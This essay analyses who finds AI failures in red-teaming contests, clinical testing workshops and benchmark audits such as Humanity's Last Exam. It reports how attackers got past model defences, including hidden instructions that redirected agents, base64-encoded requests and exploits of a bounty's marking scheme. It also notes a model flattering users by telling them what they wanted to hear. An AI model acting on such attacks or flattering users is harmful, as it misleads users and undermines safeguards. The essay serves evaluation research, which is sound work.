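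The 98% was bound to be high because it covers only the 217 people, of 504 registered, whom the researchers counted as active. To be active, a person had to solve at least one challenge, and almost anybody who solved anything would have solved the easiest one. As a share of everyone who registered, the figure was 42%. The 34% is more informative, but it doesn't separate people who failed the final challenge from people who didn't try it. Of the 217, 170 opened that challenge and 74 solved it, a success rate of 44% among those who opened it.

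Basic attack skill seems to come quickly, at least to people who enter hacking contests. Half of the active players found their first solution within about 20 minutes of opening their first challenge. Players differed much more on the last challenge, which required combining several steps.

Machines can now do some of this work too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models. On scenarios from the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, its attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human contestants' attacks. Its developers caution that people may still find kinds of attack, or situations to attack in, that the model would miss. The contest organisers had supplied the situations, so the comparison did not test the ability to find new ones.

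### Effort, selection and prizes

When a few people find most of the failures, they may be succeeding because they are experienced, or they may be equally skilled as everyone else but trying far more often. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a company should keep its testers for years.

The Gray Swan figures allow a rough check. Suppose the same 50 people made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes.

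| Contestants | Attempts per person | Successes per person | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4,780 | 152 | 3.2 |
| Other 414 | 79 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

On these figures, the top 50 succeeded no more often per attempt than the others. They had about 60 times as many successes because they made about 60 times as many attempts, averaging more than 200 a day for three weeks.

The two groups of 50 may not be the same people, since the researchers probably ranked contestants separately by attempts and by successes. If so, the 50 who tried most often had at most 88% of the successes, so their success rate was still no better than average. The 50 who succeeded most often may have beaten the average, but we can't tell by how much from the published totals.

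Even equally skilled people would get different results by chance. If 100 people with the same skill each made 79 attempts, with a 3.2% chance of success each time, about eight of them would find nothing and about four would succeed at least six times. An observer who saw only the totals might well call those four talented.

Skill may still have mattered, because not all attempts were equally hard. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants couldn't see the models' names but could switch between models, and a skilled person who attacked the toughest ones would have had a low success rate. Successes also differed in value. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of attacks, the ones that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked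 on Opus, so a tester with five successes against Opus may have contributed more than one with 150 against Qwen.

Effort also depends on success. Someone who breaks a model on the first evening is more likely to come back than someone who fails for three hours. Bozdemir and colleagues divided the active players in the September 2025 contest into those who solved at least ten challenges and those who solved fewer. Everyone in the first group opened the final challenge, compared with about half of the second. People who do well early may therefore build up both attempts and successes, whether or not they had prior experience.

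Bozdemir and colleagues call these groups "experience tiers", but the tiers are based on results in the contest, not earlier practice. In the upper tier, 73 of 124 players solved the final challenge, compared with 1 of 93 in the lower tier. This gap does not show that experience gives a large advantage, because solving the final challenge counted towards the total that determined a player's tier. All 72 players who solved every challenge were in the upper tier by definition.

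Organisers also select people before the testing starts. About 800 people applied to attack Anthropic's jailbreak defence in the bug bounty that the company announced in 2024 and reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Applicants answered open-ended questions, an AI model scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the highest scorers. Of the 405 people invited, an estimated 183 became active.

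This kind of screening makes it hard to judge the value of experience by comparing the people who get in. Suppose a veteran can win a place with ordinary answers by describing a long record, while a newcomer needs outstanding answers. The newcomers admitted will then be unusually able. If they did as well as the veterans, experience could still be valuable, because Anthropic would have chosen newcomers able enough to make up for lacking it.

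The programme also shows that experienced people can fail. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some did this kind of work full-time. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would extract answers to ten dangerous questions about weapons. Together, participants spent between 3,000 and 7,000 hours looking for one, and nobody found it. The most successful participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to only six of the ten questions, even when the researchers combined all of that person's reports. One apparent success depended on an error in how Anthropic had installed the defence.

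Prizes influence what testers look for. Anthropic paid for answers that earned at least half the marks an unprotected model's answers would get, and told participants which answers had passed. The researchers concluded that participants had mostly exploited the marking scheme rather than beaten the defence. Many answers with high marks would have been of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. The 2025 Gray Swan contest gave prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The prize for the number of successes rewards testers who find one attack that works and reuse it as widely as possible, much as Ganguli's crowdworkers did with their templates. A few testers then account for a large share of the successes, but many of those successes repeat the same discovery.

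The best direct evidence that experience helps is still *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of 92 people, cited by Inie and colleagues, that links self-rated knowledge of jailbreaking to success. Its researchers recruited participants through social media and word of mouth, and all of them had used ChatGPT before. Inie and colleagues summarise the results as showing that even people without technical training could jailbreak models effectively. Knowledge probably still helps, but the link may partly reflect enthusiasm, since keen people both read about jailbreaking and try harder at it. The study's researchers also note that self-ratings may be biased.

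Contest organisers could use records they already keep to compare newcomers and returning contestants on their first 50 attempts against the same model, before differences in persistence have much effect. They could also follow the same person from one contest to the next. The models would have changed in between, and returning contestants would still be self-selected, but this would come closer to measuring experience than a list of winners does.

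### Clinicians asking ordinary questions

Other exercises are built around subject knowledge. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals, who worked in teams to test ChatGPT on realistic clinical tasks such as planning treatment, checking facts and writing to patients. Six medically trained reviewers then rechecked the results.

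The teams wrote 376 different prompts, and the researchers ran each one on four versions of ChatGPT, including one released after the event. They judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. About half of these contained false statements, a third showed bias, nearly a quarter could have harmed a patient and a tenth breached someone's privacy. Some had more than one of these problems.

A 20% failure rate, compared with 3% in the Gray Swan contest, doesn't show that clinicians are better at breaking models. The contestants faced defences against known attacks, whereas nobody had trained ChatGPT to refuse a doctor's question about treatment. The figures also count different things, since a contestant might try hundreds of small variations of one attack.

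People needed medical training to notice some of the failures. When a supposed doctor asked at what level of pain to consider opioids for a 64-year-old Black man, ChatGPT listed his race among the factors to consider. A layperson might assume this was sound medicine. Other failures were obvious. Asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September, GPT-3.5 answered 30 November, only three months later.

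The clinicians still helped in the obvious cases, because they knew what to ask. In one prompt, a doctor asked for a sympathetic letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace, and GPT-4 wrote it. Anybody can see the privacy problem once it is pointed out, but people who deal with confidential diagnoses every day are more likely to think of testing for it.

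Provoking these failures also depended on the model version. Only 12 of the 376 prompts produced an inappropriate answer from all four versions, while 81 produced an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from a newer version. A clinician who tried a prompt once, on one version, could easily have missed the failure. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of research on false statements in medical AI, notes that Chang's teams got more of them by asking certain styles of question. Knowing which styles to try is attack skill, even when the person asking is a doctor.

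The workshop described in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) relied even more on subject knowledge. At a conference in August 2024, the organisers divided 46 people, 18 with a clinical background, into 12 groups with at least one clinical expert in each. They assumed no experience with language models and began with a warm-up exercise, then told the groups not to act as attackers. In each group, a clinician described their daily work, and the group asked one or more of four models for help with it, as a well-meaning colleague might.

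In about two hours, the groups reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers, or roughly one for every three person-hours. The most common problems were misreading images and inventing facts (six prompts each), followed by wrong medical knowledge and fixation on a misleading detail (five each). In four cases the model told users what they seemed to want to hear, and in three it left out something important.

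One prompt told GPT-4o that it was a surgeon specialising in joint replacement and described a 79-year-old woman with knee pain that shot down the back of her leg. The model recommended replacing the knee. The clinicians thought she more likely had a trapped nerve or an inflamed bursa (a fluid-filled cushion near the joint), neither of which a new knee would fix. It would be hard to write that prompt without medical knowledge, and harder to see what was wrong with the answer. In another test the group uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described how much straighter the spine had become, an error that someone without medical training could spot.

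These exercises show that people with little or no attack skill can provoke serious failures when they know a field. They don't show how much the clinicians contributed, because both exercises mixed clinical and technical people and neither compared these teams with laypeople on the same tasks. Balazadeh and colleagues recorded failures but not good answers, so their results don't show how often the models went wrong. When they repeated the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures had disappeared, in some cases even on the model that had first produced them.

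People can have useful knowledge of a subject without being professionals. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped spent up to 45 minutes each trying to get harmful replies out of a language model. They made 82 attempts, of which the researchers counted 52 as successful and 14 as ambiguous. The participants found it mentally demanding and emotionally taxing to test for harms aimed at themselves. In *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024), Guo, Venkit and colleagues analysed a university contest in which non-expert users also drew out a wide range of biases. The two groups didn't share a task, so we can't tell which did better, but a professional qualification doesn't seem necessary for provoking this kind of failure.

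### What each group found

| Exercise | Task | What came up most |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues: crowdworkers | Make an assistant behave badly | Attempts to draw out discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and unethical advice |
| Dziemian and colleagues: public contest | Make an agent take a specified harmful action, usually in secret | Agents following hidden instructions |
| Chang and colleagues: clinicians, students, technical staff | Test realistic clinical cases | False statements, bias, unsafe advice |
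| Balazadeh and colleagues: clinicians with technical colleagues | Ask for help in good faith | Misread images, invented facts, fixation on misleading details, wrong medical knowledge |

The groups found almost entirely different failures, but their tasks differed as much as their members did. Written instructions can strongly influence what testers look for. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to elicit offensive replies, and they mostly tried to do so. The Gray Swan contestants had no reason to report a wrong drug dose. None of these studies gave clinicians and jailbreakers the same model and instructions, so the separate effects of knowledge and task remain unknown.

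Still, one group or the other would probably have missed some failures. A clinician with two hours and a warm-up exercise is unlikely to find an attack that works in 21 scenarios. The person who devised that attack would probably not ask about a knee replacement, and might accept a wrong answer if they did.

A clever generalist can sometimes work around a lack of subject knowledge. CSET published an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission at DEF CON's 2024 red-teaming event. Contestants had to show that OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, behaved worse than its model card claimed. A model card is the developer's summary of what a model can do and where it falls short.

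The winner began with a jailbreak that involved Japanese and Korean and earned a small bounty. The organisers later required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages.

The winning entry was about legal advice. The winner, who was not a lawyer, first researched common misunderstandings of the law and tried to get OLMo to agree with them. This worked, but every answer needed a close reading to check whether it was wrong. So the winner switched to asking about laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", which OLMo summarised. Any summary of a nonexistent bill had to be false, so no legal training was needed to identify the error. Twenty prompts of this kind were enough to get a warning about professional advice added to the model card.

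The winner attributed the win to a general understanding of language models, a sense of which mistakes could hurt people, and a talk with an organiser that clarified the contest's aims. None of these requires years in the job. But the winner also concluded that safety testing needs subject experts, and that lawyers would have the best sense of where a model's legal safeguards fall short. A lawyer could have gone beyond the easy case of made-up laws and asked about real ones, where a wrong answer looks much like a right one and a client might act on it.

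## Choosing what to test and writing the answer key

A lawyer testing OLMo would have had the advantage of knowing what to ask. If nobody on a team thinks of a possible failure, P(choose) is zero, and so is the chance of finding it. For example, a team could test a chatbot on adult doses for a year and learn nothing about how it handles children's doses.

Many tests also depend on an answer key, a list of correct answers that somebody writes in advance so that a computer or a layperson can mark the responses. Suppose the key for a test on children's painkillers has a misplaced decimal point and gives ten times the safe dose. The marker will then fail a chatbot that gives the safe dose and pass one that gives the dangerous dose.

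The research on both problems comes from AI testing itself, but none of it compares long-serving testers with new ones.

### Instructions limit what testers find

Testers rarely choose freely what to test, because the organisers give them instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier pieces of red-teaming work, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some instructions were to find bad behaviour of any kind, while others named one risk, divided it into categories and defined each one.

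To find out how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's for its crowdworkers and one from the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the specific one added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI agent then wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, 22,500 attacks in total. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

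| Share of attacks that succeeded | Broad instructions | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, very broad and very specific instructions succeeded more often than intermediate ones, but the differences are small. Very specific instructions did better than intermediate ones only for psychological harm. For the other two harms, more detailed instructions succeeded less often. On GLM-5.2, the best-defended of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either of the narrower kinds.

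A lower success rate doesn't make specific instructions worse. An attacker told to get a ricin recipe can't switch to an easier target, as one told to cause "physical harm" can. Both results count equally towards the success rate, although the recipe is far more serious. An organiser who needs to know whether a model will explain how to make ricin has to ask attackers to try for that.

Other features of the instructions were associated with larger differences. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions formally defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. But these features were part of the original five sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may explain the differences.

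The study shows that framing matters, but its attackers were AI agents, so it doesn't show how experts respond to framing. A virologist reading the words "physical harm" might think of dangers that no AI attacker would try, or might take a narrow definition more literally than a crowdworker would. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them. Their conclusion that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" needs no experiment and holds whoever carries out the exercise.

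### Who thinks of the tests

Asking people from many fields can widen the choice of tests. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test it, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. According to OpenAI's technical report, these experts made it possible to test high-risk areas that take specialist knowledge to evaluate. In one test, GPT-4 used tools to search the chemical literature and suppliers' catalogues for compounds similar to a leukaemia drug, and found some for sale. Someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for a dangerous chemical. Few people without training in chemistry would have thought of that test or been able to set it up.

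OpenAI also acknowledged that its choice of experts influenced what they looked for, since many had similar educations and came from English-speaking Western countries. The exercise, now mainly of historical interest, had no group of generalists doing the same work, so it can't show how many of the findings depended on the experts.

Microsoft's AI red team, by contrast, moves from product to product and brings in specialists when it needs them. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to start with the harm a product could do in use and work backwards to the ways it might happen, instead of starting with a favourite attack. The same language model is riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

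Knowledge of AI models also helps testers choose what to test. A physician, for example, is unlikely to know which models can read encoded text. Large models can often read encodings such as base64, which turns a message into a string of letters and digits, so an attacker can hide a request that way. A small model may not understand the encoding at all, and testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

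Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges worked well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about weapons. In several operations, the team asked subject experts to assess content that neither its own members nor AI models could evaluate. Experts can also help before testing starts. The team was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress. The guidelines describe situations to try, such as a user who has lost a loved one, and give examples of acceptable and risky replies, so a generalist can run tests that a specialist chose.

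Microsoft's account also describes a failure that attackers tend to overlook. Most safety research assumes that the user means harm, but a well-meaning user, such as the parent asking about painkillers, can set off a harmful reply by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than giving the same reply to an attacker.

These lessons deserve some weight because the team has a lot of practice. But they are one company's description of its own methods. The team didn't test the same products with and without specialists, or count the failures that only specialists found.

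### Lived experience as a source of tests

People can also know what to test from personal experience. The 20 participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Employers, relatives and possible marriage partners often look down on such people, and many Koreans see this as a fair judgement of merit. A tester from elsewhere might not think of it as prejudice.

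The organisers gave participants optional prompt templates for getting past a model's defences, with examples about unrelated subjects. The templates helped with attack skill, but participants had to think of the situations themselves. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. That participant asked the model to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then talks about the tutor to a friend. Another asked whether to go on a blind date with a graduate of a regional university.

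The participants succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, a high rate for people with only 20 minutes of training. But no outsiders attempted the same task, so some of the success may be due to the templates or to weak defences. The participants also rated how harmful the replies were, so a lower threshold for harm would have raised the figure. The prompts are clearer evidence, since they drew on the participants' own experiences and worries. An outsider with the same templates could have written similar prompts after talking to enough graduates, but probably not in 45 minutes.

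Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and afterward they believed others valued their group less, though their own self-esteem hardly changed. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of how they reacted. One described a pounding heart, and others said they felt hurt or ashamed. This happened even though the researchers had screened out applicants with signs of trauma.

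Even so, 14 of the participants said 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were protecting other people like them. A single session can't show how months of this work would affect someone. But if the people who best understand a harm also suffer most from testing for it, an organisation may struggle to keep them, however useful their experience becomes.

### Experts against skilled outsiders with the web

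A generalist who doesn't know a subject can often look it up. That would make specialists less necessary for writing and checking answer keys, if the answers are easy to find and understand.

Rein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. A benchmark is a fixed test given to many models. The writers tried to make the questions "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person couldn't answer them even with a search engine. Specialists in each field then attempted the questions, as did highly skilled people from outside that field, who could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

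*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. The outsiders got 34% right and the specialists 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes that came to light afterwards. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, a share k who knew it would produce a score of

k + (1 − k)/4.

A score of 34% then means the outsiders really knew only about 12% of the answers, even after half an hour on the web. The specialists' 65% means they knew about 53%.

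GPQA shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are, because its question writers tried to write questions that outsiders would fail. The selection is even stronger in GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. A layperson with a search engine would do much better on a question about the safe dose of a common painkiller, because the dose is printed on the packet.

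AI models have long since overtaken the specialists on GPQA. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and by November 2025 Google was reporting 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on the Diamond subset. When models score this high, some of the answers still marked wrong may reflect errors in the key, and only someone who can work out the right answer independently can tell which ones do.

### How wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam

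The best-documented case of faulty answer keys comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that subject experts wrote. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released it in 2025, with 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how its questions were selected. Contributors wrote a question, an answer and an explanation, and several leading AI models tried to answer the question. If the models got it right, the organisers rejected it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Those questions went to human reviewers. The best 50 questions earned $5,000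 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

Screening questions against AI models was meant to keep the exam difficult, but it also favoured questions whose answer key was wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. The models correctly answer four-fifths of the 950 sound questions, so the organisers drop 760 and keep 190. When a model gives the true answer to one of the other 50, it doesn't match the key, so the organisers assume the question stumped the model and keep it. Wrong keys now make up 50 of the 240 remaining questions, or 21%, up from 5% of those submitted.

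These figures are made up, but the effect gets stronger as models improve. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the remaining questions would have wrong keys. A benchmark that selects questions this way therefore needs the most careful human checking when the models are best.

The reviewers were supposed to do that checking. They had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the best questions. But *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) didn't require reviewers to verify the whole explanation if this would take more than five minutes. GPQA's outsiders had spent six times as long on a question and usually still got it wrong. Reviewers with a relevant degree would do better, but five minutes is hardly enough to find and read the research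 behind an unfamiliar claim. The first round was also meant mainly to help contributors improve their questions.

### What the auditors checked

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts used the company's AI tools to help compare the answers and explanations with published research. FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported.

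One question was about how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour and cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. The auditors read the standard and found that the one-hour limit seemed to apply to vials but not to ampoules. An independent expert agreed that the medicine in an ampoule should be used immediately. The auditors also found a slide from a pharmacy meeting that could easily lead a reader to think the limit was one hour. A generalist checking the answer might have found that slide and approved the key.

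Another question asked what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The answer in the key was nectar. The auditors found reports of related insects feeding on nectar but none for snakeflies, and a study of stomach contents had found aphids and occasional pollen. This is weaker evidence of an error, since the auditors may have missed a paper that recorded a snakefly drinking nectar. The example also shows how narrow the necessary knowledge can be, since a reviewer with a doctorate in cell biology may know no more about the diet of snakeflies than a careful layperson does.

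In a third case, the question was which noble gas was rarest on Earth in 2002, and the key said oganesson. Chemists have made only about five atoms of it. Theory predicts that it would be a solid under ordinary conditions, and some chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. The auditors also pointed to published lists of the Earth's noble gases that leave it out. The answer depends on what the question means, so a specialist helps mainly by noticing that it has no single correct answer.

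FutureHouse thought the incentives had encouraged trick questions, which confused the people writing and reviewing them as well as the models. This is plausible because contributors earned money for stumping AI models, and reviewers had little time to check why the models had failed. But FutureHouse sells tools for the kind of literature search it used in the audit, so it had an interest in finding errors. Conflicting evidence in the literature also doesn't always make an answer wrong.

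### The reply from the benchmark's authors

Phan and colleagues, who created the benchmark, ran their own checks and added the results to their paper in September 2025. They reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They argued that these rates were in line with other difficult benchmarks and that physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

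They also explained part of the gap between 18% and 29%. Their figure for biology, chemistry and health would have risen to 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's.

Either rule can mislead. Suppose three specialists check a sound question, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting by mistake. At least one will object 14% of the time, but two or more will object less than 1% of the time. Counting single objections therefore makes a benchmark look worse than it is. But if only one of the three knows the rule about ampoules, a majority vote will keep the wrong answer. Someone therefore has to check the evidence for an objection as well as count the specialists who raised it.

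The comparison with physicians is also less reassuring than it seems, because doctors may reasonably disagree about how to treat a complicated patient, while Humanity's Last Exam told its reviewers to accept only questions with one objectively correct answer. If specialists can't agree on the answer after checking it, the question doesn't belong in the exam, even if nobody can prove the key wrong. By the paper's own figure, nearly one in five answers in these subjects was in doubt.

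### What happened after repairs

A larger review suggests that many of the errors were real. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions with the help of outside specialists and AI models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, with two independent teams of experts proposing corrections for each repair. Many questions needed changes only to the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. But among the biology and medicine questions with faulty answers, 97% of the answers were incorrect rather than incomplete or unclear.

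Models tested in early 2026 scored about 7 to 12 points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where the repairs had changed the wording or the answer, they gained 30 to 40 points.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
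| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The faulty questions had therefore produced many false failures. They had less effect on the comparison between models, since no model overtook another after the repairs. An error that lowers every model's score by the same amount barely affects a ranking, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a scientist's work.

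Some of the gain may come from how the repairs were made. Zhai and colleagues used AI models' answers to find suspicious questions and sometimes to suggest corrections. If the human experts who made the final decisions leaned towards answers that several models had given, the new key would count the models' shared mistakes as correct. Expert review reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

One repair shows how a specialist's knowledge can lead to a wrong answer key. The question was about a method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. That answer reflects real engineering experience, but the repair team decided that the question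 was about the theory. They changed the answer to all of them, which the method guarantees in theory. A second specialist was useful here for checking what the question asked, as well as whether the answer was true.

The reviewers marked the remaining 689 questions as uncertain. Some came from subjects such as the humanities, where the team had no reliable way to check answers. For others, the team lacked the necessary sources or its experts disagreed. The team attached a note to each question naming the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

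## When experience makes judgement reliable: expert-elicitation research

Even the right kind of specialist can be wrong, and two of them may give different answers with equal confidence. Whether an organisation should then trust the one who has done the work longest depends on the kind of work. The best evidence on this comes from the psychology of expertise and from expert elicitation, a field that develops structured ways to collect, score and combine expert judgements. The experts in these studies were mostly nurses, ecologists, engineers and political analysts. None of them was testing an AI system, although some were forecasting AI progress.

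### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often confident judgements are wrong. Gary Klein studied experienced firefighters who make good decisions under time pressure. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment has to be regular enough that some signs reliably go with what is happening or about to happen. The expert also needs a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

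Some nurses in newborn intensive care learned from experience to tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, a trader learns little from twenty years of picking individual stocks, because if public information could predict that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

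People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and his predictions came true.

People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, so a veteran's confidence is weak evidence that a judgement is right. For example, before OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in 2025, some testers felt that it was slightly off. How often they had found out whether similar feelings were right was a better guide to their reliability than how strongly they felt.

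Provoking failures comes closest of the three evaluation steps to meeting both conditions. A jailbreaker sees within seconds whether the model has complied and can try again hundreds of times a day, which may be why newcomers to hacking contests learn so fast. But the environment is only partly regular. The same prompt may work one time in ten, and developers retrain their models and block known attacks, so some of what a veteran has learned stops being true. Long practice should help most with what stays the same across models.

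Poor feedback is the main obstacle to learning to recognise failures. Medicine is fairly regular, and a dangerous dose is dangerous whichever chatbot suggests it. But a rater who approves a wrong answer usually never finds out. If a supervisor rechecks only the answers the rater flagged, the rater learns about false alarms but not about misses, and could grow more lenient every year while feeling more skilled. A second specialist would supply the missing feedback by rechecking a sample of the approved answers.

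Evaluators have the worst conditions for learning when they choose what to test. A team that never tests a chatbot's advice on children's doses will learn of the omission only if a wrong dose harms a child, somebody traces the harm to the chatbot, and the team hears about it. By then the people who chose the tests may have left. The feedback that does arrive can mislead the team, as it misled the physician. A team that looks for bigoted rants every year will find some each time, and may conclude that it is testing for the right things. If Kahneman and Klein are right, long service should improve evaluators' skill at attacking models more than their choice of tests.

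### Status, years of experience and accuracy

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether the experts whom others respect most give the best answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as public health, animal disease and weed ecology. Some participants were new to their field, and others had 40 or 50 years of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would answer questions about the group's field. Each person then estimated the answers to five to ten factual questions, saw the others' estimates, usually discussed them, and estimated again.

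The ratings followed years of experience fairly closely, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, but they were a poor guide to accuracy. In the second round, the correlations between people's ratings and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that more highly rated people tended to make smaller errors.

These results don't rule out a link between status and accuracy. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Five of the six second-round correlations were in the expected direction, one of them only barely. The average of all six, with more weight given to larger workshops, is about −0.18, which narrowly misses significance. If that is the true figure, status accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, too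 little to help anybody choose between two candidates. These correlations also test experience only indirectly, because they compare accuracy with colleagues' ratings rather than with years of experience.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* examines experience more directly, in 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Neither age nor previous experience giving expert advice on the reef made a clear difference to their accuracy. Those who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

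The other study is closer to an evaluator's work because its participants had to recognise a problem rather than estimate a number. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people looked for moisture damage to the skin around wounds. Those with relevant formal qualifications were significantly more accurate, but work experience made no significant difference. People who were more confident in their diagnoses were also more accurate. This is a little surprising given Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, though they say only that the link between confidence and accuracy is unreliable.

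At least one person in each of the six workshops was consistently fairly accurate, but status didn't predict who would be. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find such people is to test them.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to do this in the late 1980s. His "classical model" weights experts' opinions according to their answers to test questions. Analysts have since used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, contaminated food, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat.

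The analyst first writes seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016, how many contained salmonella? The answer was 200.

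An expert answers each question with three numbers, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values over many questions should fall into the intervals in about those proportions.

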